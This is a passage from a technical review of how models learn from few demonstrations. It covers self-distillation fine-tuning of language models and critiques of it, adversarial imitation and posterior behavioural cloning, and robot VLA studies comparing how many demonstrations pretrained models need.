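Fine-tuning on correct examples can also make a model worse. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to generate two sets of 800 correct answers. For the first set, the model worked unaided and wrote about 12,000 tokens per answer. For the second, it was given a solution first and wrote about 2,000. Fine-tuning the same model on the unaided answers lowered its AIME score slightly, from 54.8% to 51.0%, while fine-tuning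 it on the shorter answers lowered the score to 20.2%.

The short answers rarely contained words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check", and the model learnt not to use them. It then had to solve new problems in the confident style of someone who has already seen the solution. An expert's write-up with the false starts removed may have the same fault. So a good demonstration for this purpose has to show how to reach the answer from what the learner will know.

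Training on a few chosen examples therefore assumes that the starting model already has most of the abilities the task requires, and that the examples mainly teach it which ones to use and how to present the result.

### Self-distillation fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to predict the expert's exact words, though the model might have a perfectly good answer of its own. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the demonstration differently. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), runs the same model in two roles:

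1. The *student* sees only the prompt and writes an answer.
2. The *teacher* sees the prompt, an expert's demonstration for that prompt, and an instruction to answer in its own way. It doesn't write anything. It calculates, at each point in the student's answer, how probable each possible next token would be.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's, as a moving average, and the process repeats with the next prompt.

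As in DAgger, the learner gets advice about situations it reached by itself, but here a copy of the model gives the advice, so the expert doesn't have to come back.

With $x$ for the prompt, $c$ for the demonstration and $y$ for the student's answer, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x, c)}\right]$$

This is the *reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's. It is large when the student often writes text to which the teacher assigns low probability. The *forward* KL divergence swaps the two distributions and is large when the student assigns low probability to text that the teacher is likely to write. The theory supports using the reverse version, but Shenfeld and colleagues found that the forward version, computed token by token on the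 student's own answers, worked best.

The teacher is no more capable than the student, so there has to be a reason to trust it. Shenfeld and colleagues start from reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from the current policy $\pi_k$. If $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the best next policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_k(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(y,x)/\beta}$$

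Normally the reward is known and $\pi^*$ is not. The *in-context assumption* is that the model with the demonstration in its prompt already behaves roughly like $\pi^*$, so that $\pi^*(y \mid x) \approx \pi(y \mid x, c)$. Solving for the reward, and dropping constants that don't affect which policy is best, gives

$$r(y, x, c) = \log \pi(y \mid x, c) - \log \pi_k(y \mid x)$$

An answer gets a high reward if the demonstration makes it much more probable. For example, if an answer's probability is 1% without the demonstration and 10% with it, its reward is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. In expectation, a step that reduces the SDFT loss is the same as a step that increases this reward.

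The assumption requires the teacher to be good at the task and to stay close to the current model. Shenfeld and colleagues checked both on a test of calling software tools, using a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. Without demonstrations, the model chose the correct call in 42% of cases. The teacher chose it in 100%, but each of its prompts contained a correct answer to the same question. The researchers also read 50 of the teacher's explanations and found all of them valid, which is better evidence that the teacher was good at the task. The teacher was also closer to the original model than a model after ordinary fine-tuning was, with a KL divergence of 0.68 against 1.26.

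The trained student also did well. In one experiment, a model had to learn about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its pretraining had ended. The model trained with SDFT got every detail right on 89% of questions, against 80% with ordinary fine-tuning. On questions that depended on the new facts only indirectly, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, the scores were 98% with SDFT and 80% with fine-tuning.

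In another experiment, the demonstrations were answers to medical questions without the reasoning behind them. The student was a model that normally reasons at length. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%, while SDFT raised it to 43.7%. If a developer can use answers alone, expensive experts don't have to write out every step. SDFT takes about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long, but the added cost is usually small compared with paying a specialist for a day.

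### Does self-distillation improve with the model?

SDFT can only pass on what the teacher gets from the demonstration, and larger models tend to be better at learning from examples in a prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore expected it to work better on larger models. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on undergraduate chemistry questions, using three sizes of Qwen2.5:

| Model size | SDFT compared with ordinary fine-tuning |
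|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | Worse |
| 7 billion parameters | 4 percentage points better |
| 14 billion parameters | 7 percentage points better |

This is the best evidence that a method can get more out of the same demonstrations as models improve, but it covers only one task and one family of models. The researchers also varied only the size of the model, not the number of demonstrations, so the results don't show how many demonstrations SDFT saves.

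As a rough comparison, going from 50 examples to 500 raised accuracy by 15 points on the median task in Je and Raffel's experiments. At that rate, gaining 7 points would take about three times as many examples. It would take more if accuracy rose more slowly as examples were added.

Zhu and colleagues later ran SDFT on four models and got much worse results. The table gives the models' average accuracy on tool use and three sets of science questions, followed by their accuracy on the news questions.

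| Model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | SDFT | News, ordinary fine-tuning | News, SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 46.6% | 68.9% | 66.4% | 36.8% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 53.9% | 71.9% | 63.5% | 35.5% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 48.0% | 70.5% | 41.4% | 48.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 58.5% | 71.2% | 69.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

SDFT did worse on average than ordinary fine-tuning in every model, and it made Llama worse than it was before training. The news results are especially hard to reconcile with the 89% on natural disasters. Zhu and colleagues think the student's early answers about unfamiliar events are mostly wrong, so the teacher has little of use to comment on. That is plausible, but the students in the disaster experiment also started from zero.

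Part of the difference may come from tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues searched for good settings for each method they compared with their own, whereas Zhu and colleagues, who were proposing a rival method, gave all methods the same learning rate and number of passes through the data. Zhu and colleagues' results neither reproduce the size trend nor clearly contradict it, because their four models differ in family and training as well as size. At the least, SDFT seems sensitive to its settings, and a developer with few demonstrations has little data to spare for finding the right ones.

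The rival method also uses a teacher that has seen the demonstration, but the student doesn't practice. Instead, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token, given the expert's answer up to that point. Where several wordings would have worked, the teacher gave the expert's token an average probability of 55% and spread the rest over reasonable alternatives, such as "mass" for "weight". Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of the expert's token to 94%. Learning the alternatives too gave a modest but consistent gain in average accuracy, 0.6 to 1.8 points over ordinary fine-tuning on the same demonstrations.

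### What self-distillation can lose

Most critics have studied methods similar to SDFT, in which the teacher receives a model-written solution or feedback on the student's attempt. Their results may not hold for SDFT itself, but the mechanism is nearly the same.

One problem is loss of variety. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, worked out which policy this kind of training is heading for. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ penalises moving away from it, the answer is

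$$\pi_{\text{SD}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; e^{\,s(y)/(1+\beta)}\;\pi_0(y \mid x)$$

where $s(y)$ is Shenfeld and colleagues' implicit reward for the answer $y$, measured against the starting model and averaged over the demonstrations. This reward depends on how much an answer resembles the demonstrations, and not just on whether the answer is right. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 60% of the time and by geometry 20% of the time, and both are correct. Reinforcement learning that rewards them equally leaves the ratio at 3 to 1. If most demonstrations use algebra, and raise its log-probability by 1 more than geometry's, self-distillation with $\beta = 0$ moves the ratio to about 8 to 1. The common method becomes more common and the rare one fades.

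Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared self-distillation with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that generates several answers to each question and reinforces the better ones. On science questions, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model got 72.7% right at the first attempt after self-distillation and 71.9% after GRPO. With 16 attempts per question, it got at least one right on 78.7% of questions after self-distillation and 83.6% after GRPO. Both differences were larger with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. At the first attempt, it scored 69.1% after self-distillation and 62.0% after GRPO. With 16 attempts, it scored 75.5% after self-distillation and 84.0% after GRPO.

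In those experiments, the demonstrations were the model's own correct answers. In a separate path-finding task, the researchers used increasingly varied external demonstrations, but the students' answers still became less varied. Shenfeld and colleagues had found that SDFT improved results for up to 128 attempts. They compared it with the starting model and ordinary fine-tuning, but not with reinforcement learning, so both findings can be true.

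The hesitation problem also occurs with self-distillation. Kim and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model used about 183 expressions of uncertainty per answer when it worked alone and about 9 when it could see the full solution. Self-distillation trains the model working alone to imitate the answers it gives with the solution in view, so it loses the habit of questioning its own work. After self-distillation with full solutions, the model's AIME score fell by about 40%. The score fell less when the researchers removed the reasoning from the solutions and kept only the final write-up. That fits the medical experiment, where demonstrations without reasoning worked well.

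*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) reports that giving the teacher more information reduced the number of points at which a reasoning model might change direction, but hardly affected a model tuned to follow instructions. So a model that has improved by learning to reason at length can lose more from the method as a result.

Evidence about forgetting is also mixed. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model on three skills in turn, it kept the earlier skills with SDFT but lost them with ordinary fine-tuning. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a method related to SDFT to train a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. Its mathematics score rose from 33% to 56% after the first stage but fell back to 34% by the end, and its tool-use score finished at 10%, down from 49% before training. With GRPO, the model learnt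 more slowly but finished above its starting score in every category.

Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, give a theoretical reason why the method can avoid forgetting. They represent reasoning as a route through a network of steps, most easy and a few hard. A teacher that gets hints about the hard steps changes the student only at those steps, while ordinary fine-tuning changes it along the whole route and may overwrite what other tasks need. For a single task, they find little difference between the methods. The proof assumes that the pretrained model already handles the easy steps well and takes each hard step with some small probability. A hint can make a rare step common, but it doesn't help if the model never takes that step.

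### How much the demonstration contributes

Some of the gains may have nothing to do with the demonstrations. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on competition problems it had failed in all 12 earlier attempts. In fresh attempts, it solved none without help and 59% with the worked solution in its prompt. But models of three sizes acting as teachers detected an error in a partial answer at best about a quarter of the time, even with the solution available.

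Qiu and Agarwal then trained students with two kinds of teacher, one that saw the solution and one that saw only the problem. In both cases the teacher could reason at length and the student had to answer directly. The students whose teachers saw only the problem did better, by 15 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 9 points for the 8-billion-parameter one. The students apparently picked up the teacher's habit of thinking longer.

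*Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) went further and trained students to move away from a teacher that had seen the solution. Such a teacher hesitates less, so moving away from it makes the student reason for longer. This raised an 8-billion-parameter model's AIME score from about 26% to 73%. When the teacher instead saw solutions to unrelated problems, the score still reached 72%, so almost none of the gain depended on the solutions being relevant.

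Both studies used mathematics and Qwen3 models, which could already reason at length and had that mode switched off for some or all of the training. Demonstrations do sometimes contribute. In the disaster experiment, the model must have learnt from the content of the articles, because thinking for longer can't reveal which regions an earthquake struck after pretraining ended. But a higher score after training on 1,000 demonstrations doesn't show that the model learnt from them. A fair test needs a control group that gets the same training with the demonstrations missing or scrambled, and Shenfeld and colleagues don't report one.

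The kind of help the teacher gets also matters. Robert and Qader describe an experiment in which the teacher saw a critique that kept the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones. The result was 5.3 points better than when the teacher saw a standard solution. In another experiment, with a stronger model as teacher, giving the teacher only the final answer was worse than giving it nothing (59.5% against 63.0%), while step-by-step hints raised the result to 71.3%. If this holds for human help, an hour spent correcting a model's attempt could improve the model more than an hour spent writing a fresh solution.

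SDFT therefore needs a capable starting model. The model must be able to use a demonstration in its prompt to correct an attempt that may look quite different, and its attempts must be good enough to be worth correcting.

### Inferring what the expert wanted

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from demonstrations, then trains a policy to maximise that reward. The goal can be much simpler than the behaviour. A driver's steering depends on every bend in the road, but the goal of getting home quickly without hitting anything can be stated in a few words and also applies to roads the driver never took.

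Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. If every action earned zero, for example, every policy would be optimal, including the expert's. Researchers have to add assumptions to rule out such explanations. One common assumption is that the expert chooses better actions exponentially more often than worse ones, so even occasional mistakes help show how much the expert cares.

*Adversarial imitation* doesn't settle on one reward in advance. In the form that Li and colleagues analyse in their work on imitation with practice, the learner solves

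$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\;\big[J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\pi)\big]$$

where $J_r$ is expected total reward under $r$, $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate rewards. The maximum picks the reward that makes the learner look worst compared with the expert. If the learner does well even on that one, it does well on whichever reward in the set the expert really had in mind. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

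1. Run the current policy and record what happens.
2. Update the reward so that it scores the expert's recordings above the learner's.
3. Keep every model of the environment that fits the observations reasonably well.
4. Choose the policy that would earn the most under the new reward, in the most favourable of those environments.

Because of the optimism in step 4, the learner goes to places it knows little about, where it either earns the reward or finds out that it was wrong.

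Letting a learner practise can beat behaviour cloning when demonstrations are scarce, because the learner may discover how to get back to situations that the recordings cover. Suppose a task has 50 situations, 4 actions and 100 steps, and the learner may fall short of a deterministic expert by up to 10% of the maximum reward. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds that Li and colleagues collect give about 50,000 demonstrations for behaviour cloning and 5,000 for an earlier adversarial method. In the worst case, no learner that has only recordings can manage with substantially fewer than 50,000. But the adversarial method's bound also requires about 100 million practice runs, which is reasonable in a fast simulator but impossible on a real robot arm.

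A language model can practise without a simulator, because its situation is just the text so far. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment*, show that ordinary fine-tuning minimises the forward KL divergence from the expert's answers to the model's, which pushes the model to cover everything the expert wrote. Adversarial training can instead minimise the reverse divergence, which penalises the model for writing things the expert wouldn't.

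The reverse divergence requires the probability that the expert would have written a given answer, and nobody knows that number. A second network, the *discriminator*, gets around this by learning to tell the expert's answers from the model's. If $D(y \mid x)$ is its estimate of the probability that answer $y$ came from the expert, the reward is

$$r(y \mid x) = \log D(y \mid x) - \log\big(1 - D(y \mid x)\big)$$

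If the discriminator assigns an answer an 80% probability of being the expert's, the answer gets a reward of $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.4. With a perfectly trained discriminator, the reward equals the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's probability of giving that answer to the model's, which is the quantity required for the reverse divergence.

In practice, the discriminator may learn the wrong distinction. If people wrote the demonstrations and a model wrote the other answers, the discriminator can score well by detecting human turns of phrase, and the policy will then learn to imitate those without getting better at the task. Sun and van der Schaar address this by first fine-tuning the model on the demonstrations, then training the discriminator to distinguish the model's answers before fine-tuning from its answers afterward. Because both sets come from the same model, the differences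 between them are more likely to reflect what it learned from the demonstrations. They also train the discriminator only once, because alternating between training it and training a large language model is unstable and compute-intensive.

SDFT needs no discriminator because it derives a reward from how the model responds to a demonstration. This is simpler, but the reward is only as good as the model's understanding of the demonstration. A separate discriminator doesn't depend on that understanding, though it has to learn to distinguish demonstrations from the model's own outputs using only the few demonstrations available.

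### Leaving room for later practice

Whatever the source of the reward, reinforcement learning can only reinforce behaviour that the policy sometimes tries, and behaviour cloning can rule out useful behaviour before practice begins. Suppose an expert in some situation turns left 90% of the time and right 10%, and the developer has five recordings of that situation. There is a 59% chance ($0.9^5$) that none of them shows a right turn. In that case, a cloned policy that matches the recordings exactly will never turn right, so practice won't reveal whether a right turn is sometimes essential.

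Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, measure this with a number they call *demonstrator action coverage*. A policy $\pi$ has coverage $\gamma$ if, for every situation $s$ and action $a$,

$$\pi(a \mid s) \;\ge\; \gamma\,\pi^*(a \mid s)$$

The cloned policy in the example gives zero probability to something the expert does, so it does not have positive coverage. Wagenmaker and colleagues construct two tasks for which no amount of practice starting from the cloned policy is enough to find a near-optimal policy for both.

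Their alternative is to train the policy on what the expert *might* do, given the recordings, rather than only on what the expert did. In the example, if all proportions of left and right turns are assumed equally likely at first, then after five left turns the probability of a right turn is 1 in 7. With hundreds of recordings, the estimate approaches the observed frequencies and the method becomes ordinary cloning. The policy therefore varies its behaviour where demonstrations are scarce and copies the expert closely where they are plentiful. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that this variation need not make the policy perform worse than a cloned one before practice starts. They also report that it made later reinforcement learning more efficient for simulated and real robots.

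Unlike SDFT, this method doesn't require a capable starting model. Its theory assumes no knowledge of the task beyond the recordings, and the benefit comes from accounting for how little the recordings show. A pretrained model might supply a better initial guess than "all mixtures are equally likely", which would be another way for more capable models to need fewer demonstrations, but the theory doesn't cover that case.

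Supplementing a small set of demonstrations with practice requires a reward for each attempt. A policy with coverage $\gamma$ may take $1/\gamma$ times as many attempts as the expert to try a given action that the expert uses, or ten times as many at a coverage of 0.1. If a program can check the result, the extra attempts take only computing time, but if a person has to judge each one, poor coverage can use up the expert hours that the small set of demonstrations was supposed to save.

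## Robot experiments that vary the number of demonstrations

A vision-language-action model (VLA) combines a vision-language model with a second network called the action head. The vision-language model can already connect pictures with words because it was pretrained on images and text from the web, and the action head turns its output into movements. Developers train the pair on recordings from many robots, then fine-tune it by behaviour cloning on demonstrations from the place where it will work. Demonstrations are easiest to count in robot experiments because a person usually has to record each one separately, whereas nobody knows how many worked examples of a task were in a language model's pretraining data. It is also easy to see whether the robot succeeded. Theory gives little guidance on how many demonstrations a robot will need, since small errors in continuous actions can grow exponentially.

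### Six pretrained models on forty simulated tasks

Chand and Villa Floran fine-tuned six VLAs: π0, π0.5 and four versions of GR00T. They used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in four suites of ten. One suite varies where the objects are, another varies which objects they are, and a third varies what the robot has to do with them. Tasks in the fourth, Long, chain several steps together. The experiment took 120 training runs and more than 550,000 simulated attempts.

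A budget of 50 demonstrations had to cover a whole suite, so the models saw about five per task. These are their success rates at that budget (the oldest model, GR00T N1, ran only on full datasets):

| Suite | π0 | π0.5 | GR00T N1.5 | GR00T N1.6 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 63.0% | 94.2% | 73.0% | 30.8% | 60.5% |
| Object | 44.5% | 86.2% | 69.5% | 40.2% | 59.2% |
| Goal | 42.8% | 73.8% | 51.2% | 46.0% | 46.0% |
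| Long | 14.5% | 66.5% | 24.5% | 28.0% | 30.0% |

π0.5 led at every budget and needed 2 to 5 times fewer demonstrations than π0. With only 5 demonstrations for the ten Object tasks, it succeeded 23.8% of the time, while π0 managed 12.0% with 25.

The multipliers are coarse. On the Goal suite, N1.5 scored 51.2% with 50 demonstrations and π0.5 scored 50.0% with 25. Because π0.5 fell 1.2 points short, its multiplier there is 1 instead of 2, although a gap that small is well within the noise of a test with 400 attempts.

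Within the GR00T family, the older N1.5 beat N1.6 and N1.7 on Spatial, Object and Goal at every number of demonstrations tested. With 25 demonstrations on Object, N1.5 scored 46.5%, while N1.6 and N1.7 each scored about 8%. Even with 50 demonstrations, N1.6 scored below 46.5%. On Long, the newer models scored slightly higher than N1.5.

With the full training sets of 379 to 454 demonstrations per suite, the models performed almost equally well on the easier suites. Five of the six reached 97–99% on Spatial, while the same five had ranged from 31% to 94% with 50 demonstrations. Comparing the models only on the full sets would have hidden most of the differences that matter to a developer with little data.

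NVIDIA had reported better zero-shot performance for each new version of GR00T, so performance before adaptation did not predict how many demonstrations these models needed. (Chand and Villa Floran take the zero-shot ranking from NVIDIA's reports.)

Part of the gap may come from how long the models trained. Each run with few demonstrations made six to eight passes through its data, so fewer demonstrations also meant fewer training steps. The run lengths in the paper imply roughly 400 steps for a GR00T model with 25 Spatial demonstrations. With the full dataset, N1.5 took 1,400 steps to reach 70% success, N1.6 took 2,600 and N1.7 took 3,000. A developer with 25 demonstrations could easily train for 3,000 steps, and N1.6 might then perform much better. The study doesn't include such a run, so its results don't fully show whether a model needs more demonstrations or more training on each one.

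### Freezing the vision-language part

Chand and Villa Floran examined one possible cause, which is whether developers train the vision-language part of the model during pretraining. The developers of the π models trained it together with the action head. NVIDIA kept it largely frozen in GR00T, so the action head learnt to work with fixed inputs. If this choice affects adaptation, freezing the vision-language part during fine-tuning should hurt the π models more than GR00T. The table gives each model's best success rate with the full datasets.

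| Model | Spatial, all weights trained | Spatial, part frozen | Long, all weights trained | Long, part frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 97.7% | 74.8% | 85.0% | 29.5% |
| π0.5 | 97.2% | 74.0% | 98.0% | 47.2% |
| GR00T N1 | 84.2% | 76.5% | 68.7% | 57.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 98.8% | 97.0% | 89.0% | 83.5% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 97.2% | 92.8% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 97.2% | 96.8% | 89.8% | 91.0% |

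The prediction held. But the two families also differ in data, architecture and size, and Chand and Villa Floran call their evidence on causes correlational. Isolating the effect would require pretraining the same model twice with only this choice changed, and they consider that too expensive.

The choice also can't explain why π0.5 needs far fewer demonstrations than π0, since both had joint training. With the vision-language part frozen, π0.5 still did better, scoring 46.0% on Spatial with 50 demonstrations, against 37.5% for π0 with 100. π0.5 is probably more efficient because of its pretraining data, which mixed recordings from varied robots with web data and descriptions of subtasks, but this experiment doesn't test each kind of data separately.

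### One task on a cheap arm

Cowling varied the number of demonstrations for the green-ball task on a physical arm and scored 1,340 attempts. Each percentage below comes from 40 attempts. ACT had no robot pretraining. SmolVLA is a smaller VLA pretrained on recordings that users of open-source robot software shared.

| Demonstrations | 12 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 40% | 70% | 68% | 75% | 73% |
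| ACT | 3% | 28% | 45% | 93% | 88% |
| SmolVLA | 5% | 10% | 53% | 35% | 38% |

Cowling used the joint positions and the wrist camera to work out how far each attempt got. With 12 demonstrations, π0.5 reached the ball in 27 of 40 attempts and ACT in 6 of 60, so pretraining at first helped largely by getting the gripper to the right place. At every budget of 25 or more demonstrations, π0.5 reached the ball in 37 or 38 of 40 attempts but carried it away in only 28 to 31. As demonstrations increased, ACT's failures shifted from missing the ball to dropping it, and with 100 demonstrations it almost never failed.

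Robot pretraining doesn't guarantee an advantage when there are few demonstrations. With 12 demonstrations, the pretrained SmolVLA did about as badly as ACT. In 22 of its 40 attempts the arm never started moving, probably because the model had learnt to copy the idle period at the start of the recordings. Even in the other 18 attempts, it succeeded only twice.

In this experiment pretraining did not raise the ceiling, but there are two reasons not to generalise from that. First, π0.5 trained for the same number of steps at every budget, so it saw each frame about 31 times with 12 demonstrations and only about twice with 200, which may have been too little training to use the extra data. Second, Cowling froze π0.5's vision-language part. Chand and Villa Floran's results make this explanation more plausible, since freezing the same part lowered π0.5's scores by 23 points on Spatial and 51 on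 Long. A physical limit in the gripper is less likely, because ACT used the same gripper and did better.

At 17 seconds each, increasing the number of demonstrations from 12 to 100 takes about 25 minutes, not counting the time to reset the scene. Testing a policy 40 times takes between 11 and 20 minutes, also without resets, depending on how many attempts run to the 30-second limit. For a simple physical task, finding out whether the robot needs more demonstrations can therefore take nearly as much human time as recording them. Smaller tests are not very informative. When Cowling tested the same trained policy twice on the same ten layouts, the scores differed by 2 out of 10 on average, and two sets of ten attempts have to differ by about six successes before chance is an unlikely explanation.

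### The fine-tuning recipe

The way Cowling fine-tuned π0.5 affected its success rate more than most increases in data did. The model almost always failed when Cowling trained only small add-on modules but usually succeeded when the whole action head was trained, a difference of 61 percentage points. Going from 12 demonstrations to 200 changed success by less than that for every policy except ACT.

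Cowling found the better recipe by trying alternatives on one set of 100 demonstrations. With the original add-on modules, the robot succeeded in none of 10 attempts. Raising their learning rate tenfold gave 5 successes, and training the whole action head gave 9. So the add-on modules had probably learnt too slowly, and a tuned version might work. But training them for longer barely helped in two small tests.

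This complicates any claim that one model needs fewer demonstrations than another. Chand and Villa Floran used a learning rate for GR00T that was a fifth of the rate for the π models, and they treat their comparison between the two families as indicative only. Searching for a recipe also takes work, because each candidate needs trials on a real robot, with a person resetting the scene. A new model may need a different recipe from the last one.

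### The same network with more pretraining

π0 and π0.5 differ in too many parts of their pretraining to show which one made the difference. A cleaner experiment keeps the design of the network fixed and varies the pretraining deliberately. A team at the Toyota Research Institute did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). A *large behaviour model* is a policy pretrained on demonstrations of many tasks. The team pretrained one on about 1,700 hours of recordings, including more than 500 tasks of its own, then fine-tuned it on one task at a time. For comparison, it trained policies from scratch on each task. The people running the physical robots didn't know which policy they were testing.

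On five difficult simulated tasks that pretraining had not included, the pretrained model needed less than 30% of the demonstrations to match a policy trained from scratch, a multiplier of more than 3. On a real robot setting a breakfast table, the pretrained model did better with 15% of the demonstrations than the policy trained from scratch did with all of them, a multiplier of at least 6.7. Few attempts at these tasks succeeded completely, so the team mainly measured the share of intermediate steps that the robot completed. The policy trained from scratch never set the whole table.

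The Toyota team also varied the amount of pretraining, using a quarter, half, or all of its own tasks, or all of them plus public data from other robots. With 15% of the demonstrations for a new task, each increase in pretraining clearly improved the results. This is the most direct evidence in robotics that more pretraining reduces the need for demonstrations. The team suggests that less pretraining might be enough when demonstrations are plentiful.

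The experiment has some flaws. After the tests, the team found an error in how it had scaled the pretraining data. The statistics account for chance variation between trials but not between training runs. Fine-tuning also sometimes hurt performance. In a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned model did much worse than it had before fine-tuning, and in almost half of 200 attempts the robot never left its starting position.

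Before any fine-tuning, the pretrained model's performance gave little reason to prefer it to the single-task policies. It did about as well as they did on average on simulated tasks from its own pretraining, and worse in some real-world tests.

### Ten demonstrations of a new task

*The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the benefit of pretraining holds across different kinds of policy. A robot gets a video of a person doing a task, or a written description of the video, and must do the same task in its own scene. The researchers trained nine models, in fifteen variants, on 15, 30 or 45 tasks that had both human videos and robot recordings. They then fine-tuned each variant on five new tasks, with ten demonstrations per task.

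| Training before the ten demonstrations | Average success, simulation | Average success, real robots |
|---|---|---|
| None on the paired recordings | 35% | 25% |
| 15 tasks | 45% | 31% |
| 45 tasks | 55% | 45% |

The simulation figures average all fifteen variants. The real-robot figures cover four of them, with people judging success.

Going from 15 to 45 tasks improved fourteen of the fifteen variants in simulation and all four on real robots. But three variants did worse on average with this pretraining than without it. One of them, a VLA called RDT-1B, fell from 35% to 21%. π0.5 rose only from 80% to 85%. It may have had less to gain because its version without the paired recordings seems to have started from public weights that already included robot pretraining.

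ACT did surprisingly well in simulation. With a pretrained image encoder but no robot pretraining, it reached 76% from the ten demonstrations alone, whereas on Cowling's arm it succeeded once in 40 attempts after 12 demonstrations. One likely reason is that a motion planner produced the simulated demonstrations, and planned movements are easier to copy because they are more consistent than human ones. On a real robot, with human demonstrations, ACT reached 22%.

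Zhou and colleagues also changed the scene so that copying the movement would not be enough. In the hardest version, the robot might see a person fill a cup from a teapot and have to fill one from a tap. On real robots, average success after fine-tuning was 42% when the scene matched the video and 29% when the robot had to use a different kind of object. Going from 15 to 45 pretraining tasks raised success with a different kind of object from 23% to 36%. Wider pretraining therefore helped the robot achieve the purpose of a demonstration as well as copy its movements, but success was still lower than when the scene matched the video.

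### Watching the job on video

Pretraining can also use video without any record of a robot's movements. In *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation*, Chisari, Charalambous and colleagues (2026) built a policy called FLUX-mimic on a network that had learnt to predict video. The policy predicts how the scene will change and which movements go with that change. The researchers work at Mimic Robotics, which was testing its own product, and at the carmaker BMW.

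In the main test, a pair of robot arms with dexterous hands had to pick soft foam parts out of a bin and put them in ordered slots. With one hour of demonstrations, FLUX-mimic succeeded in 45% of 40 attempts, compared with 2.5% for π0.5 and 7.5% for a policy without robot pretraining. With eight hours, FLUX-mimic reached 95%. The other two reached only 82.5% and 70% with 32 hours, so FLUX-mimic needed at most a quarter as much data to match them. Even one hour contains many demonstrations, about 180 if each lasted 20 seconds, the approximate average for the company's robot recordings.

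FLUX-mimic also had a large head start because its video network, unlike π0.5, had already trained on footage from the researchers' whole industrial dataset, including the test tasks. The policy with "one hour" of demonstrations had therefore learned from many more hours of video of the same job, though without the matching robot movements. Part of that footage came from people wearing cameras and gloves, which requires no robot. A factory could collect such video while its staff work, so the approach may still save a lot of effort, but the multiplier doesn't measure how much human time it saves.

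π0.5 did poorly here partly because of the hands. Its pretraining data came mostly from robots with two-finger grippers. On the robot with dexterous hands it averaged 27.6% over four tasks, against 82.8% for FLUX-mimic, while on a robot with grippers both averaged 60% over two tasks. The model that needed the fewest demonstrations in Chand and Villa Floran's simulations, and on Cowling's arm, had no visible advantage over a policy without robot pretraining when it had one hour of data for an unfamiliar body.

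The training method affected success in this study too. When Chisari and colleagues used the same demonstrations but left video prediction out of the final stage of FLUX-mimic's training, it succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts instead of all 20.

### Practice in place of more demonstrations

A robot can also practise, if something can score its attempts. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, describe work finished at Google DeepMind in April 2024. They fine-tuned a vision-language model on demonstrations to predict the next action and also the number of steps left until the robot reaches its goal. If $d(o,g)$ is the predicted number of steps from situation $o$ to goal $g$, the reward for an action is

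$$r_t = d(o_t, g) - d(o_{t+1}, g)$$

If the model predicts 40 steps remaining before an action and 37 after it, the action earns a reward of 3. If the robot drops a part, the predicted number of steps jumps and the reward is negative. The system also uses the prediction to detect when an attempt has succeeded, so one person can watch several robots practise and step in only when something gets stuck.

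On a set of table-top tasks, practice that added 10% to the total robot time raised success from 45% to 75%, while collecting eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60%. The researchers found that pretraining on web data was essential to this efficiency, so practice is another way better pretrained models could need less human help. The weakness is that the reward comes from a model's own estimate, so a policy might learn to produce scenes that only look close to finished.

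### Company demonstrations from 2026

The newest and most striking figures come from companies that chose the tasks, ran the trials and reported the results themselves. Generalist's *GEN-1*, an April 2026 robot model announcement, gives an average success rate of 99% on tasks where earlier models reached 64%. Each result used one hour of robot data, which would again be around 200 short demonstrations. Robotics and Automation News (2026) repeats the figures as the company's claims. The announcement gives success rates for only one amount of data, so there is no learning curve from which to calculate a multiplier.

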